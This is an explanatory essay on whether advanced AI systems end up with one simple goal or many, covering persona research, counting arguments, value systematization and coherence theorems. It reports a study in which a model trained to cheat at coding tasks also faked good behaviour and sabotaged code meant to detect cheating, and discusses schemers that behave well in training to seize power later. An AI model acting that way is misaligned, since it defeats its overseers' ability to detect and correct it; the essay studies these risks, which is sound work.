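In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a similar effect from reinforcement learning in coding environments that the company had used for its real models, a more realistic setting than training on thousands of deliberately flawed programs. They first gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. As expected, the model learned to cheat, but it also began to reason about malicious goals, cooperate with users who had bad intentions and fake good behaviour. In about 12 per cent of trials on a safety research project, it tried to sabotage code that would help detect cheating.

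In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei attributes the misbehaviour to how the model saw its own character. On his account, the model was told not to cheat, cheated anyway, and concluded that it must be a "bad person". The remedy supports this explanation. When the instructions invited the model to cheat, on the grounds that this would help the developers understand their environments, cheating no longer implied anything bad about the model. It still learned to cheat but mostly did not go on to the other misbehaviour. If the cheating had simply instilled a goal of high scores, and the sabotage served that goal, permission to cheat should have made much less difference, because the rewards were the same.

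The change of character was also uneven. After ordinary safety training on chat-like requests, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved on tasks it carried out on its own. This resembles the if-else compromise in Kokotajlo's forecast, with a whole character in place of each goal. Counting goals is a poor way to describe such a system, because most of its motives come in groups and the situation determines which group is active.

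### Amodei's argument against the single goal

In his essay, Amodei uses this research to argue against a version of the instrumental convergence argument, in which an AI trained on many tasks learns that power helps with nearly all of them and then seeks it in the real world, at humanity's expense. He says people who do not build AI systems every day underestimate how often such clean stories turn out wrong. He thinks this one assumes that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and choose actions purely by whether they would achieve it.

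According to him, research on personas shows something much messier, with models inheriting a vast range of humanlike motivations from pre-training. Post-training is believed to select among these more than it gives the model a new goal. He adds that post-training can teach a model how to carry out a task as well as what to achieve. For example, a model that has learned the usual way to do accounting need not consider every possible means of balancing the books, including seizing the bank.

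Amodei still thinks such models could be dangerous, because AI systems pick up many strange behaviours, some of these will be focused and persistent, and some of those will be destructive. A model might absorb the idea of rebellion from science fiction, decide that humanity deserves to die because people eat animals, or come to believe that it is in a video game and has to defeat all the other players. Even its desire for power could be a persona, like that of someone who enjoys the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything a mastermind might accomplish. He also expects models to become more coherent over long periods as they take on longer tasks. So on his account, an AI with many motives could still end up acting on one of them.

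His evidence is about current models, and he assumes that powerful AI will probably be similar in form. Much of the disagreement depends on that assumption.

### Replies to Amodei

The reply that causes Amodei's argument the most difficulty comes from Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI designed to learn as brains do and who accepts the evidence about today's models. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) does not address Amodei directly. Byrnes begins by asking how a system could invent new sciences or build companies on its own, which it could not do by choosing actions at random. He recognises only two workable explanations. One is imitation of skilled humans, which he thinks accounts for almost all the abilities of language models. The other is consequentialism, in which a system wants the future to turn out a certain way and searches for actions that would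 bring this about. (ASI means artificial superintelligence.)

Byrnes argues that systems that imitate humans are not ruthless, because most humans are not. Consequentialist search is ruthless by default, because it turns a mild preference into something to maximise by any available means. A system that prefers the user to be happy may look for the surest way to achieve that and settle on drugging the user by force. Byrnes also argues that imitation cannot take a system far beyond what humans have already done. People created language, science and industry with nobody to copy, and he credits this to the consequentialist parts of the brain. So either language models will never become superintelligent and some other design will, or developers will give language models the full power of consequentialism. In both cases, the mild manners of today's models are little evidence of how a superintelligence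 would behave.

Even if this is right, it undermines only part of Amodei's argument. A consequentialist can have many goals, and nothing in Byrnes's reasoning reduces them to one. His reasoning bears more on how an AI would pursue its motives and whether they would still come from human writing. In a discussion below the essay, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box to make thousands of years' worth of scientific progress. The models would need some way to select which new ideas to keep. He argues that over the centuries, the effects of pre-training would fade until everything depended on that selection.

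One commenter objected that humans invent things by consequentialist reasoning and are mostly not ruthless, so a model that imitated how people learn might also inherit their restraint. Byrnes replied that language models can imitate a person before and after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but not the process of learning it. A defender of Amodei could also question whether a capable system must reason from ends to means in everything it does. A programming agent might understand that controlling the world would help it finish its software and still just write the software, because training had shaped it to write code, not to maximise the chance that the code exists. Many capable people are like this, but it is an open question whether a superintelligence could be, and we can't settle it by looking at the personalities of present models.

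The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replied to Amodei directly in *On the Adolescence of Technology*, denying that the argument about power ever assumed one narrow goal. Like Yudkowsky, he holds that an agent with many goals has as much reason to seek power as an agent with one, and he adds that power is especially useful to an agent that isn't yet sure what it will finally want. This is a good answer to the charge of a hidden assumption. He also claims that psychological complexity is a way of coping with limitations and should fade as they do, as it does when people become experts in a field. The comparison with experts doesn't establish this, because a chess grandmaster chooses moves with far less muddle than a beginner but has just as many wants outside chess.

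### Messy in a different way

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's preferences to be complicated, but they deny that they would be complicated in the way human preferences are, because the process that produces an AI is very different from human evolution. Yudkowsky complains that people who find the paperclip story too simple tend to picture an alien mind as a mutated human.

Training a model on human text does not by itself settle whether it has human motives. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares a language model to an actor who learns to imitate every drunk in a bar and does not become drunk. Predicting what angry or generous people will write requires knowledge of anger and generosity, which is different from being angry or generous. On this view, a model's personas show how much it knows about human motives, but its own motives, if it has any,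 could be different.

Marks and colleagues offer a partial answer. Post-training teaches the network to behave like an agent, and the network already contains flexible machinery for simulating agents. Training tends to reuse what exists, as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses across vertebrates. So post-training may only adjust how the network plays a helpful character, leaving the network with no separate goals of its own.

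The emergent misalignment results also favour the human pattern. Training that changed one behaviour also changed others in ways that would make sense for a human character, from hidden sabotage to open malice. A jumble of alien motives could have produced side effects that made no sense. But this evidence has limits. Models also make very unhuman mistakes, such as insisting that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these mistakes to limited ability rather than strange motives. They also acknowledge that researchers may find the parts of a network that resemble human concepts more easily than the parts that don't.

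### Who has the goals?

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant persona governs an AI system. The possibilities they describe have very different implications for the number and shape of the system's goals. The most alarming one is named after the shoggoths, shapeless monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction.

| View | What the network is like | Whose goals direct the system |
|---|---|---|
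| Shoggoth | An alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own reasons | The creature's, which could be few or many and need not resemble human ones |
| Actor | A human-like persona that in turn plays the Assistant | The hidden persona's, if it ever departs from the part |
| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses which persona to play | Those of the personas, plus a crude aim in the choosing |
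| Operating system | A simulator with no aims of its own | The Assistant's |

On the router view, a system could pursue something that none of its characters wants. If training rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, for example, the network might learn to change persona whenever a user seemed to lose interest, until it found one who held their attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement, even if every persona were sincere and none cared about engagement. Marks and colleagues expect such a mechanism to be simple, and its aim to be fairly predictable from its training.

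One of their experiments shows that the Assistant's preferences also affect what the model writes when it continues a user's message. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tossed a coin to choose between two tasks, and cut it off just before the result. Heads meant a probability question about dice, which the model likes, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water, which it strongly dislikes. The model continued the message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 variants it kept favouring the result that led to the task it preferred, while the version from before post-training typically gave the two results about equal probability.

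In that test the model was writing the user's words, so no character in the dialogue was expressing a wish. The result fits the shoggoth view, on which the network itself has preferences. It also fits the operating system view, on which post-training has raised the influence of the Assistant's traits in everything the network writes. As evidence against a strong shoggoth, Marks and colleagues note that models outside a dialogue usually continue the text. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a bare request for a poem about cats, without the usual formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and completed the file. This behaviour gives no sign of a hidden agent with plans, although a sufficiently patient agent would not reveal itself in such a case.

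### Whether reinforcement learning wears the persona away

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any personas learned from human writing. Systems that never saw a human game have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from random starting weights. It is unclear how much of this kind of learning happens when a network already has personas to draw on.

The evidence is mixed on whether post-training can create new abilities. Guo and colleagues found in 2025 that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pre-training text, which suggests that post-training mostly brings out existing abilities. In the same year, Donoway and colleagues found that small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire abilities from scratch. Marks and colleagues expect larger amounts of post-training to leave more room for goals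 that belong to no persona, particularly if AIs learn to run hundreds of factories or to interpret sensors that humans lack. But they did not find the persona model any less useful in 2025, when post-training grew substantially. Text about earlier AI systems also enters the pre-training data of later ones, so future models may have a more detailed, and possibly less human, AI character to adopt.

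A commenter on *The Persona Selection Model* on the LessWrong forum singled out the effect of more reinforcement learning as especially important, pointing to the AI 2027 scenario, in which this training comes to use more computing power than pre-training and begins to reshape the AI's motives. The closest thing to a direct observation of this is the growing deference to the grader across the o3 snapshots described in the previous section. Wanting to please an examiner is a familiar human motive, so a persona could have supplied it, but a router that learned whatever scored well would have behaved the same way.

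## Arguments that an AI's goals become simpler

A network that picks up hundreds of drives, or a large cast of characters from human writing, may not keep them all. Two arguments predict that an AI's goals will tend to become simpler. The first is that training favours simple solutions, which would apply even to an AI of modest ability. The second is that an AI's goals become simpler as it gets better at finding patterns in the world. People often mention the two together, but an objection to one may not apply to the other.

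### Why training favours simple solutions

Training scores a network on its behavior, so different goals can earn the same score. In CoinRun, for example, reaching the coin and running right scored equally well during training. Something besides the score must therefore determine which goal a network ends up with. Researchers call this the training method's inductive bias, which is whatever leads the method to one solution when several fit the data.

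In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues expect almost every training method to have a bias towards simplicity. Developers often build this bias in, for example by adding a penalty on large weights. Neural networks also tend to fit simple functions without any such penalty. A network also has a fixed size, so a compact solution leaves more room for other things that earn reward.

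The argument that shorter goals save space is weaker than it looks. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023), a report on whether AIs might fake good behaviour during training, separates simplicity that earns extra reward from simplicity that training favours for its own sake. Saved space matters only if the network can use it to score higher. That could make a real difference early in training, when the network is weak and few of its weights do anything useful. In a finished network with a trillion weights, the space that a shorter goal saves may not raise the score at all.

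The meaning of "simple" is also unclear here. One measure is the length of the program needed to do what the network does, written in a language such as Python. Carlsmith calls this re-writing simplicity. It resembles Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, and both depend on the language. "Promote justice" is short in a language that has a word for justice but extremely long in one that doesn't.

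A bias towards simplicity is one reason to expect a network to have goals at all. Suppose a network must find its way through a single long maze. A list of every turn would be a longer program than a procedure for searching any maze. Training that favours short programs might therefore produce a network that searches, even if it was trained on only one maze. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches through possible actions or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bias towards speed would have the opposite effect, because applying ready-made rules is faster than searching. A network full of such rules would look more like the bundle of drives that shard theory describes.

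The same reasoning seems to apply to the content of the goal. If many goals would produce the same behaviour in training, and training favours goals with short descriptions, then a network should be more likely to end up with one simple goal than with 200 odd ones. How much more likely depends on how much longer the description of the 200 goals is.

### What a complicated goal costs

A simpler goal may save a network very little. Whatever its goal, a network that does useful work among people needs detailed concepts of honesty, reward, human values and much else, because it has to predict how people will behave. Carlsmith makes this point about schemers, his name for AIs that perform well in training in order to gain power later. A schemer can have a simpler goal than an AI that wants what its developers want, but both have to store the same concepts. The schemer saves only on what it takes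 to pick out one concept rather than another and use it to guide the network's choices.

Some invented numbers illustrate the size of this saving. If a network has a million concepts, 20 bits are enough to pick out one of them (2^20 is slightly more than a million). An AI with 200 final goals would need 200 such pointers, or 4,000 bits, and perhaps 2,000 more to record how much each goal matters. That comes to 750 bytes, about as much as a paragraph of text. Real networks don't store their goals as lists, and there is no agreed way to measure the length of a goal inside one. Still, a complicated goal takes much less information to specify if the network already has the concepts it refers to.

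Research on personas suggests that a network can also represent whole groups of motives simply. In the emergent misalignment work, strengthening one internal feature made a model more misaligned across many unrelated questions. If a network already has a concept of a kind and honest assistant, training could perhaps instil hundreds of motives by strengthening that concept. The simplest goal for such a network might then be to act as a particular sort of person would, although a full description of that person's motives would fill a book.

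Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, draws a similar conclusion in *Value systematization*. He argues that training favours values that are simple to express in the concepts an agent already uses to predict the world. Similarly, he says, it would be bizarre for a person to value doing what God wants without believing in any gods. But he doubts that simpler values would make a network simpler overall. An AI that cared only about maximising welfare would need complicated strategies to work out when being honest, keeping promises or respecting privacy increases welfare, and its network would have to represent those strategies too.

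A schemer, like any AI with a distant goal, also has to do extra reasoning to work out why it should score well now, and it has to watch for chances to escape. Carlsmith guesses that the burden of this reasoning substantially outweighs the benefit of having a simpler goal. The argument from simplicity may therefore favour goals that match familiar concepts and lead directly to reward, and it gives little reason to expect an AI to have only one such goal.

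### Counting arguments

A related argument compares the number of possible goals of each kind. Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins during each episode, the period over which training scores its behavior. An AI that performs well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, such as wanting the coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want almost anything beyond the episode. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible over all time has a reason to collect the coins if doing so will bring it power later, and so does one that wants staples or happiness. More goals lead to schemers than to any other kind of successful AI, so, other things being equal, we should expect a schemer.

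Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and does not rely on it, because it assumes that training is equally likely to produce any individual network. People can build cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not a car. He imagines 2<sup>100</sup> schemer-like goals for every goal that isn't schemer-like. If each step of training at least halves the remaining possibilities, 100 extra steps would overcome those odds, and a very large training run may have more than a million steps. He also compares the problem to guessing where Bob went for dinner. Bob's area may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but that is weak evidence that he chose Chinese food if he might prefer Mexican.

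Carlsmith keeps a looser version, the hazy counting argument. He argues that since there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still perform well, the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think training will avoid it. He admits that this is unprincipled and informal, but some argument of this kind accounts for a good part of his estimate of a roughly 25 per cent chance that standard methods would turn a goal-directed AI of somewhat more than human ability into a schemer.

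In 2024 Nora Belrose and the shard theorist Quintin Pope argued that counting gives no evidence. They pointed out that, by the same reasoning, neural networks should never generalise, because far more of the functions that fit the training examples fail on new examples than succeed. Yet trained networks routinely do well on new examples.

One reply is to count the settings of a network's weights instead of the functions or goals they produce. Carlsmith notes that a real computer allows only a finite number of settings, so a literal count is possible in principle. A simple function can leave many weights free to take any value, so it may correspond to far more settings than a complicated one, which would help explain why networks generalise. But this reply abandons the original argument, which relied on the number of different goals that would make a schemer. The new argument depends on how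 much of the space of settings those goals occupy, which brings back the question of which goals are simple for a network.

Counting also gives no support to the paperclip maximizer in particular, because most possible goals are complicated. Each extra bit of description doubles the number of possible goals, so there are about a million goals of 20 bits and 2<sup>4,000</sup> goals of 4,000 bits. A plain count therefore favours an AI with a long list of strange wants. If training halved a goal's chances for every extra bit, that would only cancel the doubling, and the 4,000-bit goals as a group would be as likely as the 20-bit goals. Training would need a stronger bias toward simple goals to make one the likely result.

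### Ngo's argument from intelligence

In 2024, Ngo set out the argument from intelligence, which does not depend on any particular training method. He was trying to reconstruct Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting squiggles in terms that made sense to him, and he said he did not necessarily endorse the result.

Ngo's argument starts from the claim that intelligence requires compression. He describes intelligence as the ability to discover and take advantage of patterns. Someone who recognises a cat in a grid of pixels can remember "cat" and a few details instead of every pixel, and compression software saves space similarly. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter built a theory of intelligence on this idea and set up a prize for compressing text. Ngo thinks the success of models that learn by predicting raw data supports Hutter's view. He concludes that as AIs become superintelligent, strong pressures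 will compress their representations, the internal stand-ins they use for things in the world.

The next premise is that the simplest goals are additive and broadly scoped. An additive goal scores each piece of the world separately and adds up the scores, so an agent need not represent how the pieces affect one another. The smaller the pieces, the less the agent has to represent. It can check a cubic nanometre of matter for a squiggle but not for freedom or justice.

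Broad scope is also simple, because its limits can be defined with fewer edge cases. "Make as many squiggles as possible in this room" relies on the concept of a room, which depends on human conventions and has many awkward edge cases, such as doorways and open balconies. A limit drawn from physics, such as the region that a signal from here could ever reach, has far fewer edge cases. Ngo originally called the simplest goals unbounded, but changed this after the mathematician Scott Garrabrant pointed out that unbounded utility functions violate constraints on rational choice.

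From these premises Ngo infers that if the pressure towards compression never stops and applies to goals too, an AI's goals will drift towards squiggles. One objection is that an AI making squiggles when it should be working would earn less reward. Ngo replies that an AI that understands its situation may behave well during training to gain people's trust, which will help it pursue its goals later. Its behaviour would then hardly depend on what its goals are, so a penalty on complexity could simplify them without reducing its reward. The AI could therefore become increasingly misaligned without behaving any differently.

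Carlsmith considers a similar possibility, that a schemer's goals might "float around" once any of them would produce the same behaviour. He counts this as a difficulty for scheming, because an AI has less to gain from behaving well if its goals will change anyway. The pressure towards simplicity could also help developers. In *Value systematization*, Ngo describes the opposite of the squiggle story, where a misaligned goal rarely affects what an AI does and the simplest change is to drop it and let human values motivate the AI directly.

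When a commenter took Ngo to be arguing that an AI would have a single goal, he replied that his argument works equally well for an AI with many. He wanted to explain why any of the AI's goals would take the form of filling the universe with squiggles.

### Value systematization

Ngo proposes value systematization as the main way simple values might replace complex ones. He defines it as an agent learning to represent its earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler, more broadly scoped values. Scientists have often systematized beliefs in the same way. Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity, and evolutionary theory explained many separate facts about animals. *Value systematization* gives examples of how an AI might do this with its values.

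| Values an AI might learn early in training | Broader value that might absorb them |
|---|---|
| Forming emotional bonds with people, appearing trustworthy | Gaining influence over people |
| Curiosity, access to more tools, stockpiling resources | Gaining power over the world |
| Human morality, coordinating with other AIs | Benevolence towards other agents |
| Obedience, human morality | Doing what people would have wanted in some ideal setting |
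| Obedience, appearing trustworthy | Getting high reward |
| Getting high reward | Making as many squiggles of a certain type as possible |

As the table shows, systematization can end well or badly. In each case the AI could behave as before in familiar situations while valuing honesty or helpfulness only as a means to something else. Ngo is cautious about the last two rows because wanting reward is a simple value during training but has no clear meaning afterwards. He therefore expects further systematization to favour values that apply in more situations.

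An agent that systematizes its values has to balance simplicity against conservatism, Ngo's term for keeping the values it already has. People strike this balance differently in different areas. Many try to bring their moral opinions under a few principles, but hardly anyone feels a need to systematize their taste in food.

Ngo's main human example is utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total welfare. Some versions simplify more than others. Some utilitarians define welfare by a list of good things, which preserves many ordinary values but requires a long specification. Others define it as the satisfaction of preferences, including ones that seem pointless. Hedonic utilitarians reduce it to pleasure, and the most extreme would fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. If scientists could identify the small brain circuits that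 best produce pleasure, those circuits would be the squiggles. Ngo therefore sees squiggle maximizers as AIs whose motives resemble those of extreme hedonic utilitarians and develop in a similar way, but whose goal is even less appealing to everyone else.

Several readers doubted that this comparison supports the argument. Hedonic utilitarianism is a minority view among philosophers, and people who profess it still listen to complex music and raise families. Ngo agreed that most of them are not fully committed to it but found it striking that they care about hedonium at all. He also claimed that sympathy for the view correlates strongly with intelligence. One commenter replied that even if it does, the differences in intelligence between humans are too small to be evidence about something much smarter.

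The comparison is also weak because people may simplify their values to cope with limited mental capacity. One reader of the earlier post suggested that we simplify morality to reason about it explicitly, which humans can do only with a fairly small number of ideas. Ngo thinks human brains are much more constrained in size and data than artificial networks, and he expects early advanced AIs to be more conservative about their values than people are. If limited capacity leads some philosophers to hedonium, a superintelligence should have less need to simplify its values in that way.

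### Does a better map shrink the goal?

The most developed objection in the comments on Ngo's 2024 post is that he confuses an AI's description of its goal with the goal itself. Suppose a simple AI must choose 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers 1 to 10. After an upgrade, it learns the concept of an even number and can store its task as "choose an even number". The description is shorter, but the AI will accept exactly the same answers. A better map of the world would shorten the description of every goal, including very complicated ones, and would give the AI no reason to swap one goal for another.

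Ngo replied with the example of someone who thinks the Earth is flat and wants to reach its edge. Once this person learns that the Earth is round, the goal becomes very hard to represent exactly, because it now requires a detailed imaginary world in which physics as we know it is wrong and the photographs from space are fake. The natural response is to adopt a similar goal that is simple to represent in the new picture, such as going into space or reaching the poles. He thinks the same happens, less strongly, when a concept turns out to be messy. If someone had a goal about air and then learned that air is about 78 per cent nitrogen and 21 per cent oxygen with a little argon, they would have to decide how far a mixture could depart from those proportions and still count as air. They might end up caring about gases in general.

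This reply works best for goals that rest on a mistake, which some human goals may do but most don't. Clocks and gardens still exist in a physicist's picture of the world. If a superintelligence found that "clock" had no precise definition, it could decide the few borderline cases it cared about and leave the rest undecided.

Another commenter thought the argument misdescribed compression, because a good compressor keeps what matters while using less space, so an AI that compressed its goal well should still have the same goal. Someone replied that compression preserves the structure of past data but constrains the future much more loosely. This seems the better defence of Ngo's conclusion. An AI could replace "make people happy" with a simpler rule that gives the same answers in every case it has met, but the two could give different answers in the new situations that a superintelligence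 would create. However, this error would come from the limits of the AI's experience, and a more capable AI that understood its goal well enough to foresee such cases could avoid it.

### The dog and the paramecium

One commenter disputed the idea that intelligence simplifies goals, observing that smarter animals have more complicated ones. A dog's goals are more complicated than those of a paramecium, a single-celled organism, and a human's are more complicated than a dog's. Intelligent creatures may represent any given thing more compactly, but they also represent more things. The commenter wouldn't say that he represents calculus more compactly than a mouse does, because a mouse doesn't represent it at all. The mathematician Terence Tao probably stores calculus more compactly than most people, but he also wants to prove theorems that most people can't understand. Another commenter added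 that growing wiser had given him a deeper appreciation of the details of what he cared about.

Ngo's follow-up post gave up part of the original premise. A mind that kept only its most compressed knowledge would be very slow. It could in principle work out all of chemistry from the basic laws of particle physics, but this would take far too long. Intelligent minds therefore keep the details as well as the principles. His example is a park ranger who knows many facts about the animals in the park and then learns evolutionary theory. She still has to remember all those facts, but she can now group them under a few ideas and make better predictions about new animals. Ngo replaced compression with what he calls systematicity, the extent to which an agent's representations form a hierarchy in which a few simple ones at the top could regenerate the rest.

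The revised premise fits the animals better. A person has more goals than a dog and may also be able to explain them with fewer principles. But the ranger example does not show that the details become less important. After learning evolutionary theory, she still knows that otters eat fish, and that fact is no less true. An AI that found a principle behind its 200 wants might likewise still want all 200 for their own sake. Ngo's argument also needs the claim that values lower in the hierarchy become mere means to those at the top, as honesty is for a strict utilitarian.

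He gives two reasons for thinking that goals will follow beliefs. First, he doubts that a mind keeps the two separate, because wanting something is often much the same as believing that it would be good. Second, an agent with many conflicting goals and no easy way to settle the conflicts will struggle to act coherently, especially if it constantly meets cases that its old categories don't cover. General principles would help it decide. But a fixed rate of exchange between the goals would also help, and it wouldn't remove any of them.

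Ngo's revised case supports broad goals better than it supports squiggles (small repeated patterns). Even a superintelligence would need concepts at many scales, so "maximise power" or "maximise intelligence" could be about as simple for it as any molecular pattern and much closer to what it wanted before. Ngo thinks "maximise human flourishing" might be nearly as simple. He also accepts that an AI might resist simplification because it would not want its present goals to change. The next section discusses how complicated goals might survive an AI's examination of itself.

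### Yudkowsky's one-in-four estimate

Yudkowsky replied to Ngo's post in the comments but did not defend the premise about compression. He wrote that the smallness of squiggles was a natural guess, because many goals depend on the number of objects of some kind, and making small ones uses the fewest resources per object. He added that nothing else in his argument depended on their being small. Ngo then asked him for a rough number.

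Yudkowsky said he had never considered the question before that day. He gave odds of one to three, meaning that one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of its resources on tiny squiggles, but thought this might be off by one or two orders of magnitude in either direction. An error of two orders of magnitude in the odds would put the probability anywhere from about 0.3 to 97 per cent, so the estimate excludes very little.

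Ngo also asked whether an AI's goals might be as complicated as a typical person's preferences about how to organise human civilization. Yudkowsky replied that he wouldn't be shocked if they were far more complicated. He said that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, might create preferences much faster than natural selection and human learning do. He thought it much less likely that many of those preferences would survive the AI's reflection on them.

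He and Soares later made a firmer statement about present methods. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, they describe a superintelligence that uses a whole galaxy to find the tastiest cheesecake and then makes that cheesecake until the end of time. They say in a footnote that they do not really expect this. They expect real AIs to have "wildly complex" preferences only loosely related to their training.

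The two statements are compatible, because the one-in-four estimate is about how an AI would spend its resources and the footnote is about what it would want. An AI with hundreds of intricate preferences could still spend most of a galaxy on squiggles if one additive goal could always use more matter than the rest. But the footnote makes it hard to attribute Ngo's conclusion to Yudkowsky. The simplifying pressure that he and Soares describe is towards consistency. They think any method that makes an AI efficient with scarce resources tends to make its preferences add up to a single score. Their example is an AI that wants 200 strange things, including its own version of symmetry and code that uses memory elegantly, and weighs them all against one another.

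## What happens when an AI with conflicting drives revises itself

Suppose an AI runs a factory and has three drives that rank the factory's possible products differently. The first ranks staples above paperclips and paperclips above clocks. The second ranks paperclips first, then clocks, then staples. The third ranks clocks first, then staples, then paperclips. Whenever the drives disagree, the AI does what two of the three favour. Although each drive is consistent, the AI ends up with the circular preferences described in the first section: staples over paperclips, paperclips over clocks, and clocks over staples.

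If this AI became able to examine and rewrite itself, it would have several reasons to settle the conflict between its drives. Its inconsistent choices waste resources. If it builds a successor, it has to decide how the successor should choose between clocks and staples. And a fixed agreement might satisfy all three drives better than a vote on every decision. Yudkowsky and others expect pressures like these to leave a capable AI acting on a single score.

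### Losses from inconsistent choices

Suppose the factory is making clocks, the AI has 100 units of energy, and each refit uses one unit. The AI prefers paperclips to clocks, staples to paperclips, and clocks to staples, so after three refits the factory is making clocks again and the AI has 97 units left. After 33 such rounds it has one. Philosophers call this a money pump, because in the usual version a trader charges a small fee for every swap.

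The AI could escape the circle by noticing it and staying where it is. But inconsistent choices can waste resources even without a circle. Suppose the AI also makes crystals and has two factories. In the north, a unit of energy makes either one clock or five crystals. In the south, it makes either one clock or two crystals. If the AI makes clocks in the north and crystals in the south, one unit of energy at each factory makes one clock and two crystals. If it swaps them, the same energy makes one clock and five crystals.

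An AI with many factories that always made such switches would end up with a single cut-off. It would make clocks wherever each clock meant giving up fewer crystals than the cut-off, and crystals everywhere else. Its choices would look as if it were adding clocks and crystals into one total, with each clock counting as the cut-off number of crystals. This is the core of Yudkowsky's case that efficient agents come to act on one score. The example assumes that the AI considers all its factories together. An AI whose drive towards clocks was active only in the north might never notice the loss.

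### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly when an agent's preferences fit a single score. Their theorem is about lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. It has four conditions:

- **Completeness.** For any two lotteries X and Y, the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, or Y at least as high as X.
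- **Transitivity.** If it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- **Independence.** If it prefers X to Y, it also prefers some chance of X, with Z otherwise, to the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and another mixture is worse.

An agent meets all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that it ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when

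E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)]

where E is the average over the lottery's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The agent then maximizes expected utility.

The numbers come from the agent's attitude to risk. If an AI prefers clocks to paperclips and paperclips to staples, we can give clocks a score of 1 and staples a score of 0. Paperclips then score 0.4 if the AI is indifferent between getting paperclips for certain and taking a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of clocks and a 60 per cent chance of staples.

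The theorem does not imply that an agent that breaks the conditions will lose anything, so that claim needs a separate argument. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives one in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). He claims to have compelling money pumps for Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, and makes a more limited case for Continuity.

### Options that an agent cannot rank

AI safety researchers had often gone further and cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly proved that an agent must either maximize expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy, meaning one that leaves it worse off in some way it cares about and better off in none. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley went through the theorems they cited and found none that proves this. Some, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, don't mention dominated strategies. Others are about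 bets that guarantee a loss, and constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The Complete Class Theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

Completeness is the weak point. An agent that has to pick one of two options can pick arbitrarily without being indifferent between them. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it. If you have no preference with or without the extra dollar, you have what he calls a preferential gap, and your preferences are incomplete. An AI whose drives have never competed for the same resources could have many such gaps.

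A version of the money pump works on an AI with gaps in its preferences. Suppose the AI can't rank a crystal against ten clocks, or against nine. It swaps ten clocks for the crystal, then swaps the crystal for nine clocks. It now has one clock fewer than if it had refused both trades.

Thornley replies that the AI's preferences never forced it to make either swap. It could follow the rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up ten clocks, it would refuse nine. He shows that this rule protects an agent from every money pump for Completeness without ever making it act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. According to Thornley, Gustafsson's arguments for the other three conditions all assume Completeness,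 so they also fail if an agent can safely do without Completeness.

A side effect of the rule is that after giving up ten clocks for the crystal, the AI will behave as if the crystal were worth more than nine clocks. The order in which offers happen to arrive could therefore fill in some of the gaps in its preferences, especially if the AI remembers everything it has turned down and passes that record on to its successors.

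Yudkowsky replied to Thornley in the comments that if an agent has no preference between two goods, he could swap them in whichever direction helped complete a money pump, and the agent would have no reason to object. He asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that steers the future and avoids dominated strategies without maximizing a single score. He added that a rock also escapes the theorems, but only because it has no preferences. Thornley replied that a rock counts as indifferent to everything, so its preferences are complete. His own example was an arbitrarily powerful agent with a preferential gap between two of its options.

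Thornley is right about the theorems, and Yudkowsky's reply doesn't address the rule. Their practical disagreement is narrower than the post's title suggests. When a commenter argued that the most powerful agent people could build would probably be very close to an expected utility maximizer, Thornley said this could well be right. He mainly rejects the further claim that a powerful agent that starts with incomplete preferences is likely to become an expected utility maximizer later. That claim is the one that matters for an AI that revises itself, and money pumps alone do not establish it.

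### Writing down the trade-offs for a successor

An AI can act on conflicting drives for a long time without stating how they compare, because whichever drive is strongest at the moment decides. This becomes harder when the AI designs a successor. If the design does not specify how many crystals a clock is worth, the successor will settle the question in a way its designer did not choose. An AI that cares about what its successor does therefore has a reason to work out the trade-offs in advance.

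It also has to work out what each goal means. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) asks whether an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, clips so flimsy that they would snap in use, or clips in a computer simulation. If a paperclip has to have some chance of holding paper, the AI needs to keep some paper around, and perhaps some people who use it.

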